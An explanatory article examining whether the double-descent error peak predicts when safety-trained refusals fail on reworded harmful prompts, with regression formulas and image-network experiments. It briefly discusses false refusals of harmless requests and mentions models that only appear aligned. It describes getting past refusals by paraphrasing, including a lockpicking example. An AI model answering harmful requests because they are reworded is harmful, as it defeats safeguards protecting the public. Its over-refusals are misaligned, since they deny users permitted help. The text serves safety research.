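# Does the double-descent peak predict when safety-trained refusals fail on reworded prompts?

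## What is the proposed link between double descent and brittle refusals?

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model gets bigger or trains for longer. The peak lies near the point where the model can only just fit its training data. A refusal is brittle if a safety-trained language model declines a harmful request as worded in its training data but answers the same request in other words. The proposed link is that refusals fail on reworded requests for the same reason that error on new examples peaks. If so, developers could use the peak to predict when refusals will fail. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from work on related questions.

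### Training error, test error and the threshold

A model learns from training examples, each an input paired with a target output. Training error measures how badly the model does on those examples, and test error measures how badly it does on examples it has not seen. Most work on double descent concerns in-distribution test error, meaning error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. If the test examples differ systematically from the training examples, there is a distribution shift. Whether a reworded prompt counts as in-distribution or as a shift depends on how varied the training prompts were, so findings about double descent may not carry over to refusals on reworded prompts.

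A model's capacity is how much it can fit or store, usually approximated by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Practitioners kept getting good results from networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, contrary to the textbook view that test error follows a U shape as capacity grows. In that view, error falls as the model captures more real patterns, then rises as it starts to fit accidental patterns in the training set.

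Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, put both observations on one curve and named it double descent. The curve changes direction at the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model and its training procedure first fit the training data (almost) exactly. One of their experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple model whose capacity they could raise one feature at a time. With 10,000 features, the model fitted every training image but was useless on new ones. With many more features, it became more accurate on new images than the best small model. A model with more capacity than it needs for an exact fit is called overparameterised.

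### Three routes to the peak

Model size is only one way to cross the threshold. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found related effects with three different dials:

- **Model size.** They widened an image classifier step by step, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. Test error fell, climbed to a peak about where training error approached zero, and fell again.
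- **Training time.** A single large network can go through the same sequence during one long training run, because more passes over the data let it fit more of the examples.
- **Number of examples.** More data takes more capacity to fit, so adding examples can drag a model that was safely past the threshold back onto the peak. In a translation task, some mid-sized models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000.

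To cover all three, Nakkiran and colleagues defined a model's "effective model complexity" as the largest number of examples on which its training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. The threshold is where that number equals the size of the training set. The threshold therefore depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the network.

Two qualifications matter for refusals. The peak is strongest under label noise, meaning wrong or random training targets that a model can fit exactly only by memorising them. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a plain-language summary of the same work, describes the peak without added noise as smaller and easy to miss. The peak also often disappears under early stopping, which means ending training once error on held-out examples stops improving. A model stopped that way may never fit its training data exactly and so never reach the threshold.

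### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, some of them unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses comparisons between answers to make the model more likely to give the kind people prefer.

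Safety fine-tuning can happen in either of the later stages. In the supervised version, developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the ordinary data, and surprisingly few of these pairs are needed. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* in which a model trained on data containing about 5% refusals gave safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. In their own runs, 1,000 refusals among 20,000 ordinary examples raised the rate of safe responses above 90% in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

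Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of those matrices sets their size, so raising it increases the capacity available for fine-tuning. LoRA also shows why counting parameters can't locate the threshold. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) fine-tuned a small image model on 5,000 pictures, a fifth of them mislabelled. Training only a new final layer involved 19,300 parameters, nearly four times the number of examples, yet the model fitted 99% of its training labels only when the rank reached 24.

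In a hypothetical example of a brittle refusal, the fine-tuning data pairs "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" with a refusal, and the finished model declines that question. A user then writes, "My neighbour is away and the door is locked. Walk me through opening it without the key," and the model gives instructions.

The paraphrase gap measures this brittleness. It is the refusal rate on harmful training prompts minus the refusal rate on rewordings with the same meaning. A model that refuses 98% of the originals and 71% of the rewordings has a gap of 27 percentage points. The opposite mistake is a false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because its wording resembles a harmful one. Lu and colleagues give the example of a programmer asking how to "kill a python process".

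### Why the two sound alike

At the threshold, a model has just enough freedom to fit its examples, so the fit can be extremely sensitive to noise (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Nakkiran and colleagues offer the intuition that effectively only one setting of the model fits the data at that point, and there is no reason to expect that setting to be a sensible one. Well past the threshold, many settings fit, and training tends to find a smoother one.

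If the labels are refusals, a model at the threshold would decline every harmful prompt in its training set, but its contorted fit could produce any response to prompts that fall between them. That sounds much like a memorised refusal. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn’t* compares a model at the threshold to a student who memorises practice questions without learning the concepts, and the comparison suits a refusal that fails on a paraphrase well.

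There is some evidence that models tend to memorise safety data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how repetitive refusals are. In one safety dataset, under 5% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with about 20% in general instruction data. They argue that models memorise these stock phrases and overfit. When they raised the share of safety data from zero to 40%, false refusals on a test of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from an already high 63% to 84%. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace false refusals to "refusal triggers", which are cues in the wording of the training prompts, some harmless, that the model learns to associate with refusing.

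This evidence is suggestive, but it supports the proposed link less than it first appears to. Liu and colleagues describe memorised *answers*. A model that has memorised a stock apology may produce it too often, which would raise refusals on all prompts, including paraphrases. To produce the paraphrase gap, the model would have to memorise *prompts*, so that it apologises for one wording and not for another. The reliance on cues that Xue and colleagues describe is closer to explaining the gap, since a harmful paraphrase could leave out the cue. But a model could rely on cues at any distance from the threshold, and neither study varied capacity to test whether the threshold mattered.

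### What Hubinger's posts claimed

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, took an early interest in double descent through Evan Hubinger. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019) explained it to them on the day *Deep Double Descent* came out in December 2019. In Hubinger's interpretation, very few models fit the training data perfectly at the threshold, "maybe only one realistic option", so the training algorithm's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies toward some solutions over others that fit equally well) have little effect on which model it produces. Past the threshold, many models fit perfectly, and those biases determine which one training produces.

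Hubinger worried that if training is biased towards simple solutions, it might favour a model that runs its own internal search towards a goal, which Hubinger calls mesa-optimisation. It might also favour a model that pursues a simple stand-in for the intended goal, or one that only appears aligned during training. A follow-up later that month argued that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones in the relevant sense, so this bias will not fade as models grow.

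The first post doesn't mention refusals or paraphrases, and the follow-up doesn't propose the link either. Citing Hubinger in support of the link is also awkward, because his argument places the danger past the threshold, where models generalise well and inductive biases can operate freely, while the refusal hypothesis places it at the peak. Proponents of the hypothesis can fairly borrow the idea that training can reach a point where there is no longer a choice between models that fit the data.

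Later alignment work has mostly addressed the broader concern. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a learning system can favour a simpler, less accurate solution over an accurate but complex one, which is a problem if human values are complex. Marius Hobbhahn's *More findings on memorization and double descent* (2023) studied memorisation in toy models, partly in the hope of detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The AI Alignment Forum's *Double Descent* page is a stub that ranks Hubinger's first post at the top of a short list. None of the other titles mentions refusals.

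### Four predictions

To be worth testing, the hypothesis has to say something that could turn out false. It comes down to four predictions:

1. The paraphrase gap peaks where the model first fits its training refusals exactly.
2. The peak moves with the amount of data, the training time and the capacity, and it grows with label noise.
3. Beyond the peak, the gap shrinks again.
4. Training runs that differ only in their random seed differ most at the peak.

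Prediction 1 needs a definition of an exact fit, which could mean declining every training prompt or reproducing every refusal word for word. A model might do the first long before the second, so the two definitions could give quite different thresholds. A test should probably report both. It should also allow for a gap between the threshold and the peak, because even in Ma's image experiment the peak came at rank 64, well after the model reached 99% training accuracy at rank 24.

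Prediction 2 implies, counterintuitively, that training a model just past the threshold on more refusal examples could make its refusals more brittle, just as more sentence pairs hurt some of the translation models. Label noise here would mean a harmful prompt paired with a helpful answer, or a harmless prompt paired with a refusal. Experimenters can add such errors on purpose, so the effect of label noise is one of the easier parts to check.

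Prediction 3 is the most important. A gap that opens as the model comes to fit its training prompts isn't enough to show double descent, because ordinary overfitting could also produce it. But ordinary overfitting doesn't explain why the gap would close again with still more capacity or training.

If refusals behave like the simplified models studied in double-descent theory, averaging the predictions of several fine-tuned copies should narrow the paraphrase gap most at the peak (prediction 4). *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) analyses a simplified network and shows that the variation between trained models can grow without limit at the threshold, even with clean labels. This growth comes from an interaction between the random choice of training examples and the random starting weights. *Double Trouble in Double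 Descent* (2020) reports that averaging the predictions of several such models, each with different random features, shrinks the peak. The effect may be weaker in fine-tuning because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so a new seed changes less.

### A weak and a strong reading

The proposed link could be read in two ways. On the weak reading, being near the threshold adds some brittleness to what other causes produce. For example, refusals might fail mainly because the training prompts were too alike, and fail somewhat more often near the threshold. On the strong reading, refusals change at the threshold from general ones, which respond to what a request means, to memorised ones, which respond to particular training prompts. The peak would be much use as a warning sign only if the strong reading were correct.

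*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to offering a mechanism for the strong reading. It reports experiments in which tiny networks learned to compress and rebuild artificial data. The networks stored individual examples when trained on few of them, and the general features used to build the data when trained on many. Test loss had a clear bump in between, even without label noise. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes double descent as a competition between circuits, or parts of a network, that memorise and circuits that generalise.

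A peak can mark a switch between memorising and generalising, at least in toy models. But in the Anthropic experiment, the networks that memorised were on the overparameterised side of the peak, with more capacity per example. If refusals followed the same pattern, the paraphrase gap would stay wide beyond the peak, where it should shrink according to prediction 3. The order may fit the hypothesis better over training time. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that double descent shares its learning dynamics with grokking, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly, stays near chance on new examples for a long time, and only then generalises. A defender of the strong reading therefore has to specify whether capacity per example or training time is changing before prediction 3 can count for or against it. The weak reading is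 compatible with all four predictions as they stand, but also with a bump too small for any developer to notice.

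## Why does test error peak where a model can just fit its data?

To fit its training data exactly, a model at the threshold usually has to put very large weights on patterns that hardly vary among the training examples. Those patterns may vary more in new examples, and the large weights then cause large errors. Linear regression is the simplest model with this problem, and a short formula gives its test error.

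### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an example. Suppose there are n training examples and p features, and let γ = p/n. Each training target is the true weighted sum plus random noise of variance σ². The squares of the true weights add up to r², the signal strength. The excess error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true weighted sum on a new example. (It leaves out the noise in the new example's own target, which no model could predict.)

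Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training examples. When p is smaller than n, only one set of weights achieves this. When p is larger, infinitely many sets fit every target exactly, and minimum-norm least squares chooses the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training, reaches the same solution if every weight starts at zero, which is one reason to expect the linear case to help explain networks.

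Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error for independent, equally scaled features when n and p are both large:

- **Below the threshold (γ < 1):** σ²γ/(1 − γ)
- **Above the threshold (γ > 1):** r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

Below the threshold, the fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error due entirely to the noise. If X is the table of training features, with one row per example, the average squared size of that error is σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian features the trace averages p/(n − p − 1), which approaches γ/(1 − γ) as n and p grow. Roughly, n − p examples are left over to average out the noise, and this number falls to zero at the threshold.

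Above the threshold, the error has two sources. The minimum-norm solution can only combine the n directions that the training examples span, out of p in total, so on average it misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal. That gives the term r²(1 − 1/γ), which grows with p. The noise term σ²/(γ − 1) shrinks with p because extra features let the solution fit the same n targets with smaller weights. In this model, the second descent comes entirely from the noise term.

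The table gives the excess error for n = 100 and r² = 1. The discussions of missing features and regularisation below use the last two columns.

| Features (p) | γ | Noise variance 1 | No noise | No noise, half the signal in missing features | Noise variance 1, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 10.09 | 0.09 | 5.55 | 0.64 |
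| 200 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

These are large-sample values, so they are approximate at n = 100. With Gaussian features, for example, the exact average at p = 90 is 10, not 9.

With noise variance 1, going from 50 to 90 features multiplies the error by nine, and at p = 100 the formula has no finite value. The formula also covers the case where extra data hurts, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With p fixed at 100, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 raises the excess error from 1.5 to 9.1. With 200 examples, it falls to 1.

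The second descent in this table is disappointing, though. A model that ignored the data and always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1, and the model with 1,000 features does no better. If the signal is stronger, so that r² is larger than σ², the error past the threshold can dip below that of always predicting zero, but the best model still lies below the threshold. This version of the theory explains the peak but not why very large models do so well.

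The second descent is more useful in Hastie and colleagues' latent-space model, where every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying quantities. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling as p grows. Predicting that the paraphrase gap shrinks beyond the peak therefore requires an extra assumption about the data, while the peak itself requires very few.

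### Clean labels don't rule out a peak

Without noise, the peak disappears. Below the threshold, the model recovers the true weights exactly, and above it the error climbs smoothly from zero as the model misses more of the signal. This might suggest that a carefully checked safety dataset, with a proper refusal for every harmful prompt, can't produce a peak either.

Test error can peak even with clean labels if the model is misspecified, meaning that the true weighted sum includes features the model doesn't have. Let κ be the share of the signal in the features it does have. If the features are independent, the available ones can't predict what the missing ones contribute to a target, so that contribution behaves just like noise in the fit. Hastie and colleagues show that the earlier formulas still hold after κr² replaces r² and σ² + (1 − κ)r² replaces σ². The model also has a fixed error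 of (1 − κ)r² that no choice of weights can remove. In the table, a model with clean labels but half the signal in missing features has an excess error of 5.55 just past the threshold.

Misspecification can also put the lowest error on the curve past the threshold. Adding features usually captures more of the signal, so κ rises with p, and the error from missing features falls along with the noise term. This happens if κ rises slowly enough and the signal is stronger than the noise.

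For refusals, a missing feature would be anything that decided whether a training prompt got a refusal but that the fine-tuned model can't represent. For instance, annotators might have followed a policy too complex for a low-rank LoRA update to capture. A large pretrained model already represents much of what a prompt means, so the part of the labels it can't explain could be small. But the peak depends on the size of that part, which checking the labels for mistakes doesn't measure.

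### Three ingredients of the peak

The noise part of the error has a more general formula, which doesn't require independent or equally scaled features: (σ²/n) × Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ). Here Σ̂ records how much the training examples vary in each direction, where a direction is some combination of features. Σ records the same for new examples. The superscript ⁺ means an inverse that skips directions with no variation at all, and Tr is the trace. For this product to be large, three things have to come together:

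- **Weakly constrained directions.** The training examples vary only slightly along some direction, so they provide little information about its weight.
- **New examples that use those directions.** If new examples don't vary along them either, a wrong weight does no harm.
- **Targets the model can't otherwise fit.** Noise or missing features leave something over, and an exact fit has to absorb it somewhere.

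Suppose a training example has a component of 0.01 along a weak direction, and its target is off by 0.1. To fit that error using this direction alone, the model needs a weight of 10. If a new example has a component of 1 along the same direction, its prediction will then be off by 10, a hundred times the original error.

The threshold matters because the training examples' spread along their least varied direction is smallest there. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves this using the smallest singular value of the training table, which measures that spread. Adding a feature can never increase this value while the number of features, p, is below the number of examples, n, and can never decrease it once p has reached n. For independent random features, the smallest variance is close to (1 − √γ)², where γ = p/n. With 100 examples, that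 is 0.086 at 50 features, 0.0026 at 90, 0.0024 at 110 and 0.17 at 200.

A reworded prompt enters the formula through Σ. If paraphrases vary more in wording than the training prompts did, they'll make heavier use of directions that the training prompts constrained weakly. But near-identical training prompts would constrain those directions weakly at any ratio of p to n. So the formula has room for a rival explanation in which narrow data, and not closeness to the threshold, makes refusals brittle. (Minimum-norm least squares gives no weight to a direction that never varies in training, so it simply ignores that direction in a paraphrase. The directions that vary a little are the ones that cause blow-ups.)

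### The same geometry in neural networks

Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so the regression formulas don't apply to them directly. But Hastie and colleagues point out that if training barely moves a very large network from its starting weights, the network behaves approximately like a linear model whose features are fixed in advance. They also stress that networks usually learn their features during training, which could change the result considerably.

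Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, drop the linear approximation and work with the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. A small eigenvalue of the Hessian marks a direction in which the weights can move with almost no effect on the training loss. They prove a lower bound on test loss that contains a fraction with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue as its denominator. The numerator contains a measure of how often and how badly the network misses new examples, and a measure of how strongly its outputs on those examples respond to its weights. These three quantities closely correspond to the three ingredients in regression.

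Singh and colleagues use results about random matrices to show that the bound grows without limit at the threshold. The proof covers networks with a single output, trained until the loss stops falling, and it approximates the effect of adding one training example. It is still better evidence than an analogy with regression, because it applies to networks of ordinary, finite width.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a more recent review, compares the threshold to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and identifies it by the diverging variance of the fitted model. According to the review, the best solutions well past the threshold form connected valleys, so training can reach many equally good solutions. That fits the intuition of Nakkiran and colleagues that a model at the threshold has effectively one solution and a larger model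 has many.

A developer probably couldn't find the threshold precisely by measuring the Hessian. Huang and Deng note that the random-matrix law behind figures like (1 − √γ)² holds rigorously only for tables of independent data, and that the Hessians of trained networks depart from it. In many common networks, rescaling the weights can also change the curvature arbitrarily without changing any output.

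### What the experiments measured

The digit classifier of Belkin and colleagues is very close to the models that the regression theory describes. Its features were random Fourier features, which are fixed random waves computed from the pixels, and training only set the weight on each wave. Past the threshold, they used the minimum-norm solution. Both the error and the overall size of the weights peaked at 10,000 features, which was the number of training images. To illustrate why, they fitted curves through ten points using 40 random features and then 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the one with 4,000 features was much smoother, and its measure of weight size was about 159 instead of 695.

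They also trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digit images. The network had ten outputs per image, one for each digit, so the threshold came at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same count, fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, could take a billion parameters. Many ImageNet models were smaller than that, so they may have stayed on the classical side of the threshold. The count depends on how much the model has to reproduce, which is why the two definitions of an exact fit to refusals could give such different thresholds.

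Nakkiran and colleagues turned to deep networks with standard training. In their main width experiment, as described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021), they trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They randomly altered the images during training and trained for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the data).

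Lafon and Thomas describe Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis about effective model complexity, which is the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. Under this hypothesis, any change that raises this number will reduce test error if the number is sufficiently far below or above the size of the training set. If the two are about equal, such a change might reduce or increase test error.

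The hypothesis is therefore weaker than the famous curve suggests. Under it, test error can peak near the threshold but doesn't have to, and "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. Measuring the effective complexity of a refusal fine-tuning run would take training runs on several dataset sizes, and the result would show a developer where to look for a peak but not whether one exists.

Whether a peak appears seems to depend heavily on label noise. In the regression formula, the noise term is proportional to the noise variance σ², so doubling the variance doubles the noise's contribution to the peak. Deep networks follow the same trend, though not necessarily in the same proportion. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that the peak's height rises with the share of wrong labels. Gu (2024),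 in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, reran the width experiments on three types of image network with 0%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong, and without explicit regularisation. The peak grew with the noise but didn't appear in every setting. Anyone who expects a peak in safety fine-tuning should therefore be able to identify the source of the noise, or of misspecification that has the same effect.

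### Why the peak can appear during training

A network's number of parameters stays fixed during training, so a peak over training time needs further explanation. Part of the explanation is that networks learn different things at different speeds. They tend to fit correctly labelled examples first, because those share patterns, and mislabelled ones later. Test error rises while the network is fitting the mislabelled examples. It is less clear why the error then falls.

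Test error seems to fall a second time during training only if the network is large enough. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports experiments on convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Only networks wider than the threshold width went through this second descent, and the test error of narrower ones did not come down within 4,000 epochs.

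In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) studied the networks' internals as this happened. They trained three fully connected networks, with three, five and seven layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The seven-layer network learned the clean examples in its first 100 epochs. Its test loss then rose as it fitted the mislabelled ones, and fell again from about epoch 7,000. The two smaller networks showed no second descent, even though they trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the seven-layer network. Yet by the end all three had fitted the clean and mislabelled examples about equally well.

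Fitting the training data is not enough to produce the second descent, even with much more training. This is a reason not to assume that test error has passed its peak once a model declines every training prompt.

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, propose that overparameterised networks learn to separate mislabelled examples from the useful information in the clean ones, which would limit the harm from the wrong labels. Kubo and colleagues found some support for this in the later layers of their networks, where internal activity for mislabelled pictures grew steadily less similar to activity for correctly labelled pictures of the same class. But their five-layer network separated the two about as well as the seven-layer one without showing a second descent, so separation can be at most part of the mechanism.

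### How regularisation and early stopping remove the peak

Regularisation is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ridge regression, the standard version for linear models, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Along a direction in which the training data have variance s, plain least squares multiplies the noise by 1/s, while ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s + λ)², which stays small even when s is close to zero.

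In the example with 90 features and noise variance 1, the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r² = 0.9. Along the weakest direction, where s is about 0.0026, this cuts the noise multiplier from about 380 to about 0.003. The penalty also makes the model underestimate the true weights, but the reduction in noise far outweighs this. In the table's last column, the error rises gently from 0.41 to 0.95 with no peak. The penalty can change the error curve even more when the model is misspecified. Hastie and colleagues give an example in which the error with the best penalty is lowest at around γ = 1, where unpenalised regression does worst.

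Cross-validation can choose the penalty without knowing σ² or r². It tests different penalties on held-out examples, and in the large-sample limit the penalty it picks does as well as the best one.

Early stopping has much the same effect, because gradient descent learns strongly constrained directions quickly and weakly constrained ones slowly. With a step size of 0.1, a hundred steps bring the weight for a direction of variance 1 almost to its final value, but the weight for the weakest direction in the 90-feature example gets less than 3% of the way. Stopping there keeps most of the useful fit and avoids most of the blow-up.

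Neural networks have a version of the ridge penalty called weight decay. Reducing it raises a model's effective complexity, so it is another way to move a model across the threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance, partly because we shouldn't expect it under early stopping and stochastic gradient descent (the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step). This is a fair description of careful training but slightly overstated, since stochastic training can still show the effect if it runs for long enough, as it did in Gu's experiments.

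This weakens the case for the proposed link, because a developer who tunes training on held-out prompts will tend to remove the peak without looking for it. But the held-out prompts would have to include paraphrases, because tuning on prompts that resemble the training set reduces in-distribution test error, and the best settings for that may not be the best for reducing the paraphrase gap.

### Is parameter count the wrong axis?

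Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that double descent is partly an artefact of what is plotted on the horizontal axis. They reanalysed Belkin and colleagues' experiments that didn't use deep learning, and argue that each experiment switches from one way of adding parameters to another exactly where the peak appears.

The clearest case is decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions until each reaches a "leaf" with a prediction. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the training data. Because that tree could grow no further, they then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Test error follows a U-shaped or flattening curve as leaves are added, but only falls as trees are added. Joining the two curves produces double descent. Curth and colleagues could shift the peak, or get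 rid of it, by starting to add trees earlier.

Adding a feature to a regression can also have two different effects, though this is less obvious. Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm regression with more features (p) than examples (n) is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the p features into n summary features without using the targets, and the second runs ordinary least squares on those summaries. Past the threshold, a new feature therefore improves the summaries while the number of fitted weights stays at n. They moved the peak away from p = n by fixing the number of summaries at other values, and produced several peaks by alternating between adding summaries and improving them. They also produced a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

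They instead measure complexity by an effective number of parameters. All these models predict by taking a weighted combination of the training targets. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over inputs and multiplied by the number of training examples, n. For a method that averages the k nearest training examples, it equals n/k, so more averaging means lower complexity. When test error is plotted against this measure, computed on test inputs, the double-descent curves become the textbook U shape.

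For the regression in the table, the effective number on test inputs is about 100, 900, 1,000, 100 and 11 as p rises from 50 to 1,000. By this standard, the model with 1,000 features is the simplest of the five. In this example, though, the measure is exactly n/σ² times the noise part of the error, so high "complexity" and a large error from noise are the same thing by construction. The measure describes the peak accurately in other terms, but a developer couldn't use it to predict one without first working out how the model treats test inputs.

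Curth and colleagues limited their claims to methods outside deep learning. A follow-up from the same group, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), extends the measure to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds a similar pattern. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters falls on test inputs while it keeps rising on training inputs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) takes a compatible view. It points out that double descent is decades old and occurs in linear models, and that larger models in the second descent can be simpler in another sense, by being more compressible. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) finds double descent in regressions with fewer features than examples and attributes it to shrinkage, which pulls weights towards zero, rather than to overparameterisation.

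The peak is still real. Test error in unpenalised regression does rise sharply at p = n, and Curth and colleagues describe their account as complementary to the theory that predicts this. They object to treating the threshold as the cause of the second descent, and to using a parameter count to locate it. Effective model complexity does not rely on a parameter count, but it still ties the peak to an exact fit.

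For refusals, this means that raising the LoRA rank, training for longer and adding examples may not be interchangeable ways of approaching one peak. In minimum-norm regression, the effective number of parameters on the training inputs is exactly n for every model past the threshold, because the model reproduces every training target. A developer would therefore have to use new inputs to distinguish a model just past the peak from one far beyond it.

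## Are models most sensitive to changed inputs at the threshold?

Models are often most sensitive at the interpolation threshold when the changes are small and random. In linear regression and in several image networks, a given change to an input alters the output most near that threshold. This pattern doesn't hold for systematic changes, which push many inputs in the same direction. In some experiments extra capacity made models worse at handling systematic changes, and in others models with nearly equal test scores handled them very differently. Paraphrasing may be a systematic change, so the pattern for random changes may not apply to reworded prompts.

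### Two parts of the paraphrase gap

New harmful prompts from the same source as the training set make it possible to split the paraphrase gap into two parts:

- **Ordinary test error:** the refusal rate on training prompts minus the refusal rate on new prompts from the same source.
- **Extra error from the shift:** the refusal rate on those new prompts minus the refusal rate on rewordings.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of its training prompts, 92% of new prompts from the same source and 71% of rewordings. Of the 27-point gap between training prompts and rewordings, 6 points are ordinary test error and 21 come from the shift in wording. Double-descent curves directly describe only the 6 points. If being at the peak doubled those 6 points without changing the other 21, the gap would grow from 27 to 33 points, which would hardly make the peak a useful warning sign. For the peak to be useful,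 the error from the shift would have to peak there too.

The split is imperfect because a reworded training prompt covers a topic the model has already seen. It could therefore be easier than a new prompt, which would make the second part negative. Experimenters could avoid this by rewording the new prompts too.

### Sensitivity in linear regression

In linear regression, the error from a small shift does peak at the threshold. Take n training examples and p independent Gaussian features of variance 1, with p < n − 1. Now move an input by δ, a list of changes with one entry per feature. For an ideal paraphrase the right answer stays the same, so the prediction shouldn't move. But the fitted weights contain errors, so it moves anyway, by an amount with variance

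σ²‖δ‖²/(n − p − 1)

where σ² is the noise variance and ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. With 100 examples, the divisor is 49 at 50 features and 9 at 90 features. The same change to an input therefore disturbs the prediction with more than five times the variance.

In minimum-norm regression past the threshold, the noise contributes a variance of σ²‖δ‖² × n/(p(p − n − 1)). For a change with ‖δ‖² = 1, this variance is about 0.10σ² at 110 features and 0.005σ² at 200, compared with 0.11σ² at 90. So the sensitivity peaks in the same place as the test error.

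This happens because a typical new example has a squared length of about p, so replacing ‖δ‖² with p in the first formula gives the excess error on new examples. In this model, sensitivity to small changes and ordinary test error from noise are almost the same quantity. If refusals behaved this way, a double-descent curve would predict the paraphrase gap well.

The formula assumes that the training examples vary equally in every direction. If their variance along δ is s instead of 1, the result is divided by s. With 50 features and s = 0.01, a change with ‖δ‖² = 1 produces a variance of about 2σ², which is 18 times the variance with 90 features and s = 1. Narrow training data can therefore matter much more than closeness to the threshold, even in the model that best suits the hypothesis.

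### Small changes to images

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* tests something similar in deep networks of 64 different widths, trained on the partly mislabelled CIFAR-10 images described earlier. It measures how steeply the loss changes when the training images are altered slightly by removing each image's least important components, and averages the results over many such alterations.

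Sensitivity peaked at the threshold and then fell quickly as the networks got wider. The peak appeared around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, but was higher around the mislabelled ones. The same pattern held without added label noise on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and few examples of each. Sensitivity at the training examples also followed the double descent of the test error in translation models built on the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

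The share of altered images that kept their training label does not fit the hypothesis well, though, because it rose steadily with width and did not dip at the threshold. The loss around the training images did peak, but loss also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers. A refusal rate is more like the share of labels kept. The accuracy gap between original and altered images could still peak, because accuracy on the originals reaches 100% at the threshold while accuracy on the altered ones lags behind. But if refusals followed this pattern, a model at the peak would refuse at least as many rewordings as any smaller model.

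The sensitivity peak also appears when the network has learned nothing useful. When every training label was random, test accuracy was close to chance at all widths, and sensitivity still peaked near the threshold. Wide networks gave the wrong label smoothly and confidently across the whole neighbourhood of a mislabelled image. Similarly, a large model fine-tuned on a harmful prompt mistakenly paired with a helpful answer might answer most rewordings of that prompt, which would make its behaviour consistent under paraphrase but unsafe.

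In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) blended training images three at a time in different proportions and mapped the class the network assigned to each blend. With 20% of labels wrong, the maps broke into many small regions at the width where test error peaked. Much narrower or wider networks had fewer, smoother regions.

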